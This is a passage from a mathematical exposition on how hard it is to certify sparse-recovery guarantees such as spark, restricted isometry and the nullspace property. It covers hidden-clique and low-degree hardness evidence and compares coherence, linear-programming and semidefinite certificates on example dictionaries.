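It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether l1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse code. A kernel vector that violates the condition certifies a negative answer, so the problem is coNP-complete. The proof applies to general matrices but not directly to normalised dictionaries, because the columns in this construction do not have unit length and rescaling them would change α_k. The difference between the two cases also shrinks as the graph grows, so the proof does not rule out a fast algorithm that approximates α_k to within 1 per cent.

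Bhattiprolu's theorem that distortion is hard to approximate does not rule out such an algorithm, because a subspace can have high distortion and a small α_k. Suppose the kernel consists of the multiples of one vector with 10,000 entries, where one entry accounts for 30 per cent of the sum of absolute values and the others share the rest equally. The kernel's distortion is about 30, against a minimum of 1, but α₁ is only 0.3, so l1-minimisation recovers every 1-sparse code.

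## Are typical dictionaries easier to certify than the worst ones?

The matrices in the worst-case proofs encode cliques, covers or logical formulas, so an engineer is unlikely to encounter one in practice. A fast test could fail on all of them and still work on almost every dictionary that people use. The usual model of a typical dictionary is a Gaussian matrix, whose entries are independent normal random numbers with variance 1/n, so every column has length close to 1.

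A matrix has the restricted isometry property (RIP) at sparsity s if δ_s is at most some chosen δ. Gaussian matrices very probably have it. Wang, Berthet and Plan (2018), in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, show that the probability of failure is at most

2 exp(s ln(9ep/s) − nδ²/256),

where e is Euler's number. For a fixed δ, this is tiny as long as s stays below a constant times n/log p. The constant 256 is pessimistic. For n = 1,000,000 and p = 2,000,000, sharper standard bounds put δ₁₂₅₀ below 0.4, which is small enough for l1-minimisation to recover every 625-sparse code.

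But nobody knows a polynomial-time test that confirms this for a given matrix. Coherence works only up to sparsities of about √n, reduced by a logarithmic factor, or s ≈ 55 for this matrix. Koiran and Zouzias (2012) point out in *Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* that more elaborate tests based on semidefinite programming also stop at the order of √n. Someone who draws such a matrix can be almost certain that it is good up to s = 1250 but can quickly prove it only up to about 55.

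### A test that may err in one direction

Wang and colleagues define an average-case certifier as an algorithm that outputs "no" for every matrix with δ_s greater than δ, and outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3 when the matrix is random. A "yes" therefore guarantees that δ_s is at most δ, but the certifier may also output "no" for some matrices that meet this bound.

A program can easily meet either requirement alone, the first by always answering "no" and the second by always answering "yes". Checking every set of s columns meets both whenever random matrices have the property, but it takes far too long.

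A fast certifier would also solve the problem of constructing RIP matrices. Explicit constructions have barely passed sparsity s = √n. The best one that Koiran and Zouzias cite, by Bourgain and colleagues, reaches s = n^(1/2+ε) for a small constant ε. With a certifier, we could instead draw random matrices until one passed, which would take at most 1.5 draws on average.

The first requirement makes certification difficult. Almost no Gaussian matrix is bad, but the certifier must also reject a matrix that looks Gaussian and in which someone has hidden a bad set of columns.

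### The lazy algorithm

Koiran and Zouzias found a way to certify sparsity s by checking smaller sets of columns. They prove that if the columns have unit length and 2 ≤ m ≤ s, then

δ_s ≤ δ_m · (s − 1)/(m − 1).

The proof is an averaging argument. When the columns have unit length, the squared length of Dx equals that of x plus a term for each pair of columns d_i and d_j, which is 2x_i x_j times their inner product. If x has s nonzero entries, then for every choice of m of them, the pair terms add up to at most δ_m times the squared length of that part of x.

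If s = 5 and m = 3, adding these inequalities over all the choices counts each pair three times and each single entry six times. Three times the full sum of pair terms is therefore at most 6δ₃ times the squared length of x, so δ₅ ≤ 2δ₃. The same count gives the general factor (s − 1)/(m − 1). For m = 2 the theorem reduces to the coherence bound, since δ₂ = μ.

The "lazy algorithm" computes δ_m by checking every set of m columns, multiplies it by (s − 1)/(m − 1) to get an upper bound on δ_s, and answers "yes" if the bound is at most δ. In a Gaussian matrix, δ_m grows only like √(m log p/n), so the bound shrinks like 1/√m as m increases. It falls below δ when m is about s² log p/(δ²n). Since there are at most p^m sets to check, the running time is p^(s²/n), ignoring factors of log p and 1/δ² in the exponent.

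With m = √n, the algorithm certifies sparsities of order n^(3/4), again up to logarithmic factors. With m = (log p)³, it takes only quasipolynomial time and certifies sparsities larger than √n by a factor of log p.

The table gives s²/n for Gaussian matrices with twice as many columns as rows. The last column shows how large m must be for δ = 0.8 if we estimate δ_m by a standard bound.

| Dimensions n | Sparsity s | s²/n | Set size m for the lazy algorithm |
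|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | about 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 4 | about 800 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 25 | about 4,800 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | about 260 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 | about 21,000 |

The set size is roughly 200 times s²/n in most rows because the simple exponent omits some factors. Even the first row is infeasible in practice, since it requires checking every set of 200 columns out of two million. In the third row, the algorithm is almost no faster than checking sets of 5,000. So s²/n describes how the running time grows, in that doubling s roughly quadruples the exponent, but it badly understates the running time at any particular size.

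### Cliques hidden in random graphs

Koiran and Zouzias also gave a reason to doubt that a polynomial-time certifier exists. In a random graph on v vertices where each pair has an edge with probability ½, the largest clique typically has only about 2 log₂ v vertices, or roughly 80 for v = 10¹². If a clique of about √v vertices is added, a polynomial-time algorithm can find it. If the added clique has v^c vertices with c below ½, nobody knows how to find it, or even detect it, in polynomial time. Many researchers believe that this is impossible.

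Koiran and Zouzias turn the graph into a matrix with 0.3/√v for each edge, −0.3/√v for each missing edge, and ones on the diagonal. With very high probability, this is the Gram matrix of some v × v matrix, which they use as the dictionary. A clique of k vertices then gives k columns whose inner products are all positive. The squared length of the sum of these columns is 1 + 0.3(k − 1)/√v times what it would be if they were orthogonal. In a graph without a planted clique, the positive and negative inner products largely cancel in every set of k columns.

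For v = 10¹², δ_k is about 0.003 or more with a hidden clique of 10,000 vertices, and very probably at most 0.001 without one. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would detect the clique.

Both values are far below 0.414 and tend to zero as the graph grows. Koiran and Zouzias acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out an algorithm that separates very small constants from those above, for example, 0.1. Such an algorithm could certify most random matrices at a useful δ.

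Wang and colleagues moved the argument to random matrices with independent entries, including Gaussian ones. They also weakened the assumption by allowing the hidden object to be any subgraph with unexpectedly many edges, so their result would still hold if someone found an algorithm that exploits special properties of cliques. They conclude that, for any α below 1, no polynomial-time certifier works throughout the range where n is at least s^(1+α) log p/δ². The coherence test already works when n is about s² log p/δ², so under their assumption it is close to the best possible polynomial-time test.

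*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) identifies two gaps in earlier work. The hard cases still had δ tending to zero, and the argument could not show that certification takes more than about p^(log p) steps, because an exhaustive search finds the hidden subgraph in that time.

### Hiding a sparse vector

Ding and colleagues close both gaps with a different hidden object and a different kind of evidence. They compare two ways of generating a matrix.

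In the first, all the entries are independent Gaussians. In the second, we choose a secret vector x with about s/2 nonzero entries in random positions, each equal to √(2/s) or −√(2/s), so that x has length about 1. We then draw each row of the matrix as before, but shrink its component along x so that the variance of that component is multiplied by ε. As a result, Dx has squared length about ε.

For a given δ, Ding and colleagues set ε = (1 − δ)/(2(1 + δ)). If δ = 0.4, then ε is about 0.21. The matrix shrinks the squared length of x to about 21 per cent of its original value, while δ_s ≤ 0.4 would require at least 60 per cent. The sparse vector x is not in the kernel, but it is much closer to it than the property allows.

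Suppose we had a certifier. On a matrix with a hidden vector, δ_s is very probably greater than δ, so the certifier must return "no". On a purely Gaussian matrix, it usually returns "yes", as long as s is below a constant times n/log p. The certifier could therefore tell the two kinds of matrix apart, so if telling them apart takes a long time, certification does too.

A rough calculation shows why small sets of columns do not reveal x. Take n = 1,000,000, p = 2,000,000, s = 1000 and δ = 0.4, so that x uses about 500 columns. For ten of these columns, the best combination has a squared length about 1.6 per cent below normal. But a matrix without a hidden vector has so many sets of ten columns that chance can produce a drop of about 4 per cent in one of them. For 100 of the 500 columns, the drop is about 16 per cent, which is more than the roughly 11 per cent that chance can produce. In general,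 the hidden set becomes distinguishable from chance when we look at about s² log p/n of its columns, which is also the set size that the lazy algorithm needs.

### What low-degree polynomials cannot detect

A better algorithm might avoid searching through sets. Ding and colleagues rule out a large class of such algorithms, those that compute a polynomial in the matrix entries and compare its value with a threshold. For example, the sum of the squared inner products between columns is a polynomial of degree four. Polynomials of degree about log p can approximate many methods based on eigenvalues, because repeatedly multiplying a matrix by itself makes its largest eigenvalue dominate the result. In several well-studied problems, such polynomials perform as well as the best known polynomial-time algorithms.

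The low-degree advantage measures how well these polynomials can do. It is the largest value, over all polynomials f of degree at most D, of the average of f over matrices with a hidden vector divided by the square root of the average of f² over purely Gaussian matrices. If a polynomial reliably separated the two kinds of matrix, it would average 1 on those with a hidden vector and stay close to 0 on the Gaussian ones, so the ratio would grow without limit as the matrices grew. If the advantage stays bounded, no polynomial of degree at most D can reliably separate them.

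Ding and colleagues compute its square by drawing two secret vectors x and x′ independently and averaging a power series in their squared inner product. The vectors rarely have many nonzero positions in common, so the average squared inner product is only 1/p. The first term after the constant is therefore (1 − ε)²n/(2p), which is below ½. The later terms give more weight to the rare pairs that overlap heavily. Ding and colleagues bound the d-th term by a constant times R^d, where R is, up to small corrections,

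(1 − ε)² · (n/p + 4√2 · √(Dn/s²) · √(n/p) + 6Dn/s²).

If D is much smaller than s²/n, the last two terms in the bracket are negligible. Since n ≤ p, R then stays below 1, and the sum of the series is bounded however many terms it has. So a polynomial must have degree at least on the order of s²/n to detect the hidden vector.

Evaluating a general polynomial of degree D takes about p^D steps. This suggests that certification takes about p^(s²/n) steps for any fixed δ between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The lazy algorithm matches this. The lower bound holds only as the matrices grow, so it does not give a minimum number of steps for any row of the table.

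The same calculation is also relevant to finding a planted sparse vector. The kernel of the matrix with a hidden vector is a subspace of dimension p − n that approximately contains x. If this dimension is proportional to p, the calculation suggests that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover x once s exceeds √p by more than logarithmic factors. Known linear programming methods work up to about that point. The calculation does not apply to the subspaces of much smaller dimension that other researchers have studied, where the number of nonzero entries in x may be proportional to p.

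### The conjecture and its counterexamples

The step from low-degree polynomials to all algorithms is a conjecture. Ding and colleagues state it informally, for "natural" testing problems, and say that a proof seems out of reach because it would imply P ≠ NP. Without the conjecture, their theorem rules out only low-degree polynomials.

Hopkins gave a precise version in his 2018 thesis. In this version, no efficient algorithm can succeed if the low-degree advantage stays bounded and three conditions hold. The data without a hidden structure must have independent, uniformly random entries, relabelling must not change the distribution of the data with the structure, and the algorithm must tolerate some random noise.

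The noise condition is meant to exclude cases such as systems of linear equations modulo 2. Low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish random equations from equations with a common solution, but Gaussian elimination can. This method fails once a small fraction of the equations are wrong.

The precise conjecture is false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, hide the values of a polynomial over a finite field in a random array of bits. Any small collection of entries looks perfectly random, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage. But an algorithm for decoding error-correcting codes detects the hidden values in quasipolynomial time, even when the data is noisy. A polynomial-time algorithm works for a similar construction with rectangular arrays. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, uses another construction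 from coding theory to refute the polynomial-time version for symmetric problems, and extends the result to Gaussian data.

Buhai and colleagues list the version by Ding and colleagues among the variants of the conjecture that people have relied on. That version is restricted to "natural" problems, which protects it from a formal refutation but makes it hard to say which problems it covers. In his 2025 survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, Alexander Wein, one of Ding's co-authors, accepts that Hopkins's conjecture is false and uses the name loosely for the belief that low-degree predictions are right for a certain class of problems.

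None of these counterexamples provides a faster certifier. They work because the hidden data satisfy strong algebraic relations that survive some noise, and a random sparse vector creates no such relations. The same is true of the polynomial-time algorithm in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026), which solves certain noisy systems of equations that are exponentially hard according to low-degree predictions. That problem also lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required.

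*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a less artificial counterexample that is closer to certification. In its problem, a small fraction of the data points lie on a hidden line or another subspace of small, fixed dimension. Low-degree polynomials fail to detect the subspace, but a simple algorithm finds it by looking for a few points that are almost linearly dependent. A certifier also looks for near-dependence, but in the hard range x combines more than √n columns, and small subsets of them look random. The data points in the counterexample also vary widely in length, even when there is no hidden subspace, whereas the lengths of Gaussian columns vary little.

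Lattice reduction is a more direct threat to arguments about hidden vectors. It finds short integer combinations of given vectors, and Mao notes that it can beat low-degree predictions when there is no noise. If ε were zero, some columns of D would add up to exactly zero with suitable signs. Lattice reduction could find those signs in polynomial time, given enough digits of the entries, even though D is otherwise random.

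But ε is fixed and positive in the argument by Ding and colleagues, so the signed sum of the columns is far from zero. The exact relation that lattice reduction requires therefore does not exist. According to Buhai and colleagues, lattice reduction methods fail even when the noise tends to zero. These methods do not affect the evidence that certification is hard.

That evidence is good but falls well short of a proof. The lazy algorithm dates from 2012, and the lower bound shows that substantially improving its exponent would require a method that low-degree polynomials cannot imitate. Ding and colleagues also note that the problem closely resembles sparse principal component analysis, except that there the variance along a sparse direction is larger than normal instead of smaller. For sparse principal component analysis, the low-degree predictions agree with the best known algorithms. Buhai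 and colleagues advise caution about using low-degree bounds as evidence for new and little-studied problems, and argue that decades of failed attempts may be as strong a reason as any to believe a problem is hard. There have been fewer such attempts at certification than at the hidden clique problem.

### From Gaussian matrices to learned ones

A trained dictionary is not a Gaussian matrix. Ding and colleagues doubt that their proof extends easily even to other random matrices. The theorem by Wang and colleagues covers many distributions but requires independent entries, whereas training adjusts all the entries together.

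The differences could make certification easier or pointless. Structure can help, as it did for the Fourier matrices whose spark follows from number theory. But learned columns may be strongly correlated. If two columns have an inner product of 0.7, then δ₂ is at least 0.7, so the answer for δ = 0.4 is "no" and is easy to prove.

There is also no agreed distribution of learned dictionaries, so it is unclear on which inputs a certifier would have to be right most of the time. A test designed for learned dictionaries could return "no" for every Gaussian matrix and still be useful. Such a test would not distinguish Gaussian matrices from those with a hidden vector, so the lower bound of p^(s²/n) would not apply to it.

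## Which guarantees can be computed quickly, and how much do they prove?

If P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time test that never wrongly certifies a dictionary must also fail to certify some good ones. These tests compute one-sided bounds, such as a lower bound on the spark or an upper bound on δ_s or α_k. The fastest takes one matrix multiplication. The slowest can run for days on a dictionary with a few hundred columns, and it does not always prove more than the faster tests.

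### Coherence and cumulative coherence

The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix DᵀD, which contains all inner products between columns. Computing it takes about np² multiplications, which take seconds for thousands of columns.

Gershgorin's theorem turns μ into a bound on the restricted isometry constant. It states that every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies close to some diagonal entry, at a distance of at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. The Gram matrix of s unit-length columns has ones on the diagonal and s − 1 other entries in each row, none larger than μ. Its eigenvalues therefore lie between 1 − (s − 1)μ and 1 + (s − 1)μ, so

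δ_s ≤ (s − 1)μ.

If (s − 1)μ < 1, no eigenvalue is zero, so the s columns are independent. This proves that spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

A single pair of similar columns makes this bound weak. The cumulative coherence, also called the Babel function, is less sensitive. Let B(m) be the largest sum of absolute inner products between one column and m others. To compute it, we sort the off-diagonal entries in each row of the Gram matrix by absolute value, add up the m largest absolute values, and take the largest sum over all rows. Gershgorin's theorem gives δ_s ≤ B(s − 1), so any s columns are linearly independent if B(s − 1) < 1.

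Suppose each column has an inner product of 0.5 with one partner and at most 0.01 with every other column. Since μ = 0.5, coherence proves only that the spark is at least 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for 1-sparse codes. But B(50) is at most 0.5 + 49 × 0.01 = 0.99, so any 51 columns are independent. The spark is therefore at least 52, and all 25-sparse codes are unique.

Cumulative coherence helps less with recovery. For any h in the kernel, each entry h_i equals minus the sum of the other entries h_j, each multiplied by the inner product of d_i and d_j. Summing this relation over any k entries shows that l1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse code if B(k) + B(k − 1) < 1. With the same partners, B(2) + B(1) may be as large as 1.01, so the test certifies recovery only for k = 1.

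### A dictionary of 32 columns

A small dictionary shows how far these bounds can be from the true values. Sylvester's construction of Hadamard matrices starts from the number 1. Each step arranges four copies of the previous matrix in a square and reverses the sign of the bottom-right copy. Four steps give a 16 × 16 matrix H with entries 1 and −1 and orthogonal columns of Euclidean length 4. The dictionary D = [I, H/4] consists of the 16 coordinate vectors and the 16 columns of H/4. Jokar and Pfetsch used a dictionary of this kind in the experiment described earlier.

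Two coordinate vectors have inner product 0, as do two columns of H/4, and every mixed pair has inner product 1/4 or −1/4, so μ = 1/4. No pair of orthonormal bases in 16 dimensions has a smaller coherence. *Row-sparse ah-symmetric reflexive generalized inverses with a few extra rows* (2026) points out that the columns of an n × n orthogonal matrix have unit length, so some entry must be at least 1/√n in absolute value.

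The coherence bound guarantees that the spark is at least 5, so 2-sparse codes are unique. Cumulative coherence gives no stronger guarantee, because all the nonzero inner products between different columns have the same magnitude.

A better bound uses the fact that D consists of two orthonormal bases. Write a nonzero kernel vector as (u, w), where u holds the coefficients of the coordinate vectors and w those of the Hadamard columns. Then u = −(H/4)w, so no entry of u is larger than a quarter of the absolute sum of w. If u has a nonzero entries, its absolute sum is therefore at most a/4 times that of w. In the same way, if w has b nonzero entries, its absolute sum is at most b/4 times that of u. Together these inequalities require (a/4)(b/4) ≥ 1, so ab ≥ 16. Two positive numbers with a product of at least 16 have a sum of at least 8, so the kernel vector has at least eight nonzero entries.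 For any two orthonormal bases, the same argument gives

spark(D) ≥ 2/μ.

The spark of this dictionary is exactly 8, so all 3-sparse codes are unique. The first four columns of H/4 add up to a vector with ones in positions 1, 5, 9 and 13 and zeros elsewhere. This vector is also the sum of four coordinate vectors, so it has two different 4-sparse codes. To confirm by brute force that the spark is at least 8, a computer would have to test all 3,365,856 sets of seven columns.

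The bound also determines the spark of the 10,000-dimensional dictionary of coordinate and Fourier vectors from the first section. The dictionary's coherence is 0.01, so its spark is at least 200, and the Dirac comb shows that it is at most 200. For the corresponding dictionary in dimension 10,007, the bound is still about 200, but the spark is 10,008.

For a union of L orthonormal bases with coherence μ, Gribonval and Nielsen proved that the spark is at least L/((L − 1)μ), which is close to 1/μ for large L. With three bases and μ = 1/4, this bound is 6, while the general bound 1 + 1/μ is 5. *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) constructs dictionaries whose spark equals the Gribonval–Nielsen bound, so nobody can improve it using only μ and L.

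### Linear programming bounds on the nullspace constant

Coherence uses the inner products of each column with the others. *On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization* (Iouditski and Nemirovski, 2008) instead uses linear programming to choose a separate comparison vector for each column, which takes the place of the column itself in the inner products.

If x is in the kernel of D, then Dx = 0, so x = (I − YᵀD)x for any n × p matrix Y. The nullspace constant α_k is the maximum sum of the k largest absolute values of the entries of x, over kernel vectors x whose entries have absolute values summing to 1. The relaxation replaces x with (I − YᵀD)x and drops the requirement that x be in the kernel. Allowing more vectors can only raise the maximum, so the relaxation gives an upper bound on α_k.

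It is also easy to compute. The maximum now occurs at a vector with a single nonzero entry, so the bound can be computed by summing the k largest absolute values in each column of I − YᵀD and taking the largest sum. A linear program finds the Y that minimises this bound. If the minimum is below ½, l1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse code, and every k-sparse code is unique.

Any Y gives a valid bound, so a verifier does not have to trust the solver or worry about its rounding errors. Given Y, the verifier can confirm the claim with one matrix multiplication and a sort.

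The matrix Y can also be seen as a compact way to store many dual vectors. A dual vector certifies one code by matching its signs, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that such a guarantee does not automatically hold for all sparse vectors at once. But Y provides an approximate dual vector for every k-sparse code. If z lists the code's signs, that vector is Yz, and its inner products with the columns differ from the entries of z by at most the computed bound. For a 512 × 1024 dictionary and k = 10, Y has about half a million entries and covers all of the roughly 3.4 × 10²⁶ sign patterns.

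The coherence test is the special case Y = D/(1 + μ). With this choice, no entry of I − YᵀD exceeds μ/(1 + μ) in absolute value, so α_k is at most kμ/(1 + μ). This bound is below ½ exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. An optimised Y is therefore never worse than the coherence test.

For k = 1 the relaxation is exact, and the problem splits into p separate programs with n unknowns each. For larger k it does not split, and with n = 230 and p = 256 the program has more than 120,000 constraints and a similar number of unknowns. Solving the k = 1 problem and using its Y for larger k takes less computation.

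Iouditski and Nemirovski also searched for kernel vectors that prove recovery can fail. Their search starts with a guess at which k entries of a kernel vector are largest and what signs they have. A linear program then finds the kernel vector with the largest total on those entries, and the search updates the guess to match that vector and repeats. The k largest entries' share of the vector's total magnitude never falls from one round to the next. If it reaches ½, the vector proves that l1-minimisation fails for some k-sparse code.

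They tried these methods on random matrices, including some made of randomly chosen rows of a Fourier or Hadamard matrix. The true limit for each matrix lies between the last two columns of the table.

| Matrix | Size n × p | k certified by coherence | k certified by linear programming | Largest k not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 128 × 256 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourier rows | 128 × 256 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
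| Hadamard rows | 128 × 256 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Gaussian | 230 × 256 | 2 | 17 | 41 |
| Hadamard rows | 230 × 256 | 6 | 18 | 28 |
| Gaussian | 512 × 1024 | 3 | 10 | 61 |
| Gaussian | 921 × 1024 | 4 | 32 | 161 |

For Gaussian matrices, linear programming certified sparsity levels several times higher than coherence did, although a wide range remained undecided. The bound worked best on a matrix that blurs a 32 × 32 image. Coherence could not certify even 1-sparse codes for this matrix, but linear programming certified k = 5, and the search ruled out every k above 7. Only the version that needs less computation was run on the matrices with 1024 columns. It took about an hour and a half for the 512 × 1024 matrix on one core of a laptop processor of the time.

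The certificate also covers noisy data and codes that are only approximately sparse. Suppose the columns of Y have length at most β and the computed bound is α < ½. If the true code and the l1-minimiser both reproduce the data to within ε, the absolute differences between their entries add up to at most

(4kβε + 2t)/(1 − 2α),

where t is the total of the absolute values in the true code outside its k largest entries. A bound just below ½ is therefore a weak guarantee, because the error can be very large.

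For the 16 × 32 dictionary, we can take Y = 0.8D. Every column of I − YᵀD then has 17 nonzero entries, all equal to 0.2 in absolute value, so α_k is at most k/5. This certifies recovery for k = 2, with an error of at most 32ε when the true code is exactly 2-sparse. For k = 3 the bound is 0.6, which is too large to certify recovery. Because of the dictionary's symmetry, no other Y gives a smaller bound for k up to 5, so optimising Y does not improve on the coherence guarantee.

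Yet l1-minimisation recovers every 3-sparse code of this dictionary, as the inequalities for pairs of bases show. Let U and W be the sums of the absolute values of the entries in the two halves of a kernel vector. If the three largest absolute values all lie in the first half, their total is at most U and at most 3W/4, so it is at most 3/7 of U + W. If two lie in one half and one in the other, their total is at most 5/12 of U + W. Therefore α₃ is below ½, and the linear program fails to certify a guarantee that we can prove by hand.

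### Semidefinite relaxations

d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui (2008), in *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming*, relaxed the same quantity differently. They write α_k as the largest value of x·y, where x is a kernel vector whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The entries of y are at most 1 in absolute value, and their absolute values add up to at most k. For a given x, the best y has a 1 or −1 at each of the k largest entries of x, so x·y is their total.

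They then replace every product of two entries of x and y with a separate unknown. The unknowns form a 2p × 2p matrix. If it comes from actual vectors x and y, it has no negative eigenvalues and its rank is one. All the conditions except the one on the rank define a semidefinite program, an extension of linear programming that general solvers can handle. Dropping the rank condition again admits more solutions, which gives an upper bound on α_k. The solutions of higher rank make this bound loose. The proof that the spark is hard to approximate linearised quadratic equations in the same way, and it had to exclude solutions of higher rank.

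Any feasible solution of the semidefinite program's dual with a value below ½ certifies that α_k < ½. A verifier can check this certificate by confirming that one matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The solution of the original program can also provide evidence against recovery. Random Gaussian vectors with this solution as their covariance matrix lie in the kernel, and in six of the experiments, one of these vectors proved that α₅ > ½.

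d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui compared the two relaxations on 600 random matrices with 40 columns. The semidefinite bound was smaller in 563 cases, but never by more than about 0.04. For 20 × 40 Gaussian matrices, the median bounds on α₃ were 0.67 from linear programming and 0.65 from the semidefinite program. They tested Gaussian, Fourier and ±1 matrices with four different numbers of rows each, and judging by the medians, both relaxations certified the same k in all 12 cases.

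Both relaxations did well at this size. For Fourier matrices with 20 and 24 rows, they typically certified k = 2 and k = 3, and the search found counterexamples for every larger k. But √n is only about 5 here, so the experiments could not show how the methods behave when k is far above √n.

The semidefinite program is also much slower than linear programming. With an algorithm designed for larger instances, it took ten minutes to prove that α₁ < ½ for a Gaussian matrix with 100 columns and more than 37 hours for one with 500. Linear programming computes α₁ exactly, and in the other experiments it took under three hours for a 716 × 1024 matrix.

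Bounding the restricted isometry constant requires the smallest and largest squared lengths that Dx can have when x is an s-sparse unit vector. The standard relaxation, which comes from sparse principal component analysis, replaces the products x_i x_j with a p × p matrix X. The squared length of Dx becomes the sum of all the entries of X, each multiplied by the inner product of the two corresponding columns. The relaxation keeps three conditions:

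- X has no negative eigenvalues.
- Its diagonal entries add up to 1.
- The absolute values of all its entries add up to at most s.

The last condition replaces the sparsity requirement. The absolute values of the entries in an s-sparse unit vector add up to at most √s, so the absolute values of the pairwise products of its entries add up to at most s. Every s-sparse unit vector therefore satisfies the conditions, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true minimum and the relaxed maximum is never below the true maximum. Together they give a valid upper bound on δ_s. According to d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui, two 2008 papers used semidefinite bounds of this kind to test restricted isometry, one by d'Aspremont, Bach and El Ghaoui and the other by Lee and Bresler.

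For the 16 × 32 dictionary, symmetry again lets us solve both semidefinite programs by hand. The nullspace relaxation gives α_k ≤ k/5 for k up to 5, the same bound as linear programming. The restricted isometry relaxation gives the Gershgorin bound, δ_s ≤ (s − 1)/4. At s = 5 this bound reaches 1 and proves nothing, although the true δ₅ is about 0.61. None of these relaxations improves on coherence for this dictionary. The argument about pairs of bases gives the exact spark in a few lines by using the split of the 32 columns into two orthonormal bases, which a general-purpose relaxation cannot use.

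### Why the tests stall near √n

All these tests are limited because the Gram matrix of p columns has rank at most n, and a matrix of such low rank cannot be close to the p × p identity.

For coherence, this follows from the eigenvalues. The Gram matrix has p ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to p, and at most n of them are nonzero. Their squares therefore add up to at least p²/n. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries, to which the diagonal contributes only p. The off-diagonal entries must supply the rest, so

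μ² ≥ (p − n)/(n(p − 1)),

which is known as the Welch bound. For a 512 × 1024 dictionary, μ is at least 1/√1023. The general coherence bound can then never prove a spark above 33 or certify uniqueness beyond k = 16, although almost every such dictionary has spark 513.

In the linear program, we can choose Y freely, but YᵀD still has rank at most n. Suppose that, for some k, the k largest absolute values in each column of I − YᵀD add up to at most ½. Then every diagonal entry of YᵀD is at least ½. By the same eigenvalue argument, which loses a factor of two because YᵀD need not be symmetric, the squares of the entries of YᵀD add up to at least about p²/(8n). In each column of I − YᵀD, the absolute values outside the k largest are at most 1/(2k), so for k up to √p, the squares of all the entries of I − YᵀD add up to at most p²/(4k²). If p is much larger than n, the identity matrix has little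 effect on the sum of squares, so both bounds can hold only if k² is at most about 2n.

Iouditski and Nemirovski prove a precise version of this limit. If p ≥ 32n, their method cannot certify any k of 2√(2n) or more. For n = 512, that rules out k = 64 and above. They call this result "really bad news" and say they do not know whether another efficient method could avoid it. Nearly square dictionaries can avoid the limit. For the 230 × 256 matrices in the table, the values k = 17 and 18 are already slightly above √230 ≈ 15.

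They also prove that if δ_m ≤ δ, the method certifies every k below (1 − δ)√(m − 1)/(2√2·δ). For example, if δ is ¼ for m = 10,001, l1-minimisation recovers every 5000-sparse code, but linear programming is only guaranteed to certify k up to 106. In their words, the test recovers at least the square root of the true level, up to a constant factor.

The semidefinite relaxations fail because they measure the sparsity of a matrix X by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This sum is small when X is built from one sparse vector, but it is also small when X is nearly diagonal, even if X involves every column. For example, the identity matrix divided by p satisfies the condition for s = 1.

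d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui, who credit the idea to Nemirovski, use this to construct a false counterexample for any dictionary with p = 2n. Its kernel has dimension at least n, so there is a matrix Q that projects onto an n-dimensional part of it. The absolute values in Q add up to at most p√n, so those in X = Q/n add up to at most 2√n. The diagonal entries of X add up to 1, and it has no negative eigenvalues. For any s ≥ 2√n, X therefore satisfies all the conditions of the restricted isometry relaxation. But D sends every column of Q to zero, so the relaxed minimum is zero and the bound on δ_s is no better than 1. The relaxation reaches this conclusion whether or not the dictionary has a sparse kernel vector.

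A similar construction with Q shows that the bound on α_k is at least ½ when k = √p. For a 512 × 1024 dictionary, the nullspace relaxation therefore cannot certify k = 32, and the restricted isometry relaxation cannot prove δ₄₆ < 1. More columns make the problem harder. Three different tests, including the linear program, were all limited to sparsities of order √n. Wang and colleagues include Lee and Bresler's test among those that must fail for p ≥ 2n unless n is of order k².

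Sum-of-squares relaxations extend the semidefinite programs above by adding unknowns for products of four, six or more entries, and conditions that these products must satisfy. Each level gives a bound at least as tight as the one before, but the programs grow quickly. With 1000 columns, the level that includes products of four entries needs a matrix with about 500,000 rows. Any fixed level still takes polynomial time, so if the low-degree prediction of Ding and colleagues is right, none of them certifies restricted isometry for typical Gaussian matrices at sparsity much beyond √n.

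Another approach is to test a weaker condition. Bi and colleagues introduced two restricted nullspace properties in an earlier 2024 paper, and *Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) proves that the robust versions are strictly weaker than the usual robust nullspace property, so more matrices satisfy them. But they still impose a requirement on every set of k columns, which is why the older conditions are hard to check. A certificate for them would need its own relaxation.

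## How large a dictionary can exact solvers handle?

The quick tests often leave a wide range of sparsity levels undecided. Exact methods search until they have an answer, but their running time is hard to predict. NP-hardness implies that they will be slow on some dictionaries, but not necessarily on all. The size they can handle in practice has to be found by experiment, and the experiments described below use dictionaries with 30 to more than 1000 columns.

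### An integer program for the spark

An integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers and companies solve such problems routinely, so good general-purpose solvers exist. Tillmann (2019), in *Computing the Spark*, expressed the spark in this form, with three variables for each column j:

minimise y₁ + … + y_p, subject to

- Dx = 0;
- −y_j + 2z_j ≤ x_j ≤ y_j for every j;
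- z₁ + … + z_p = 1;
- every y_j and z_j is 0 or 1.

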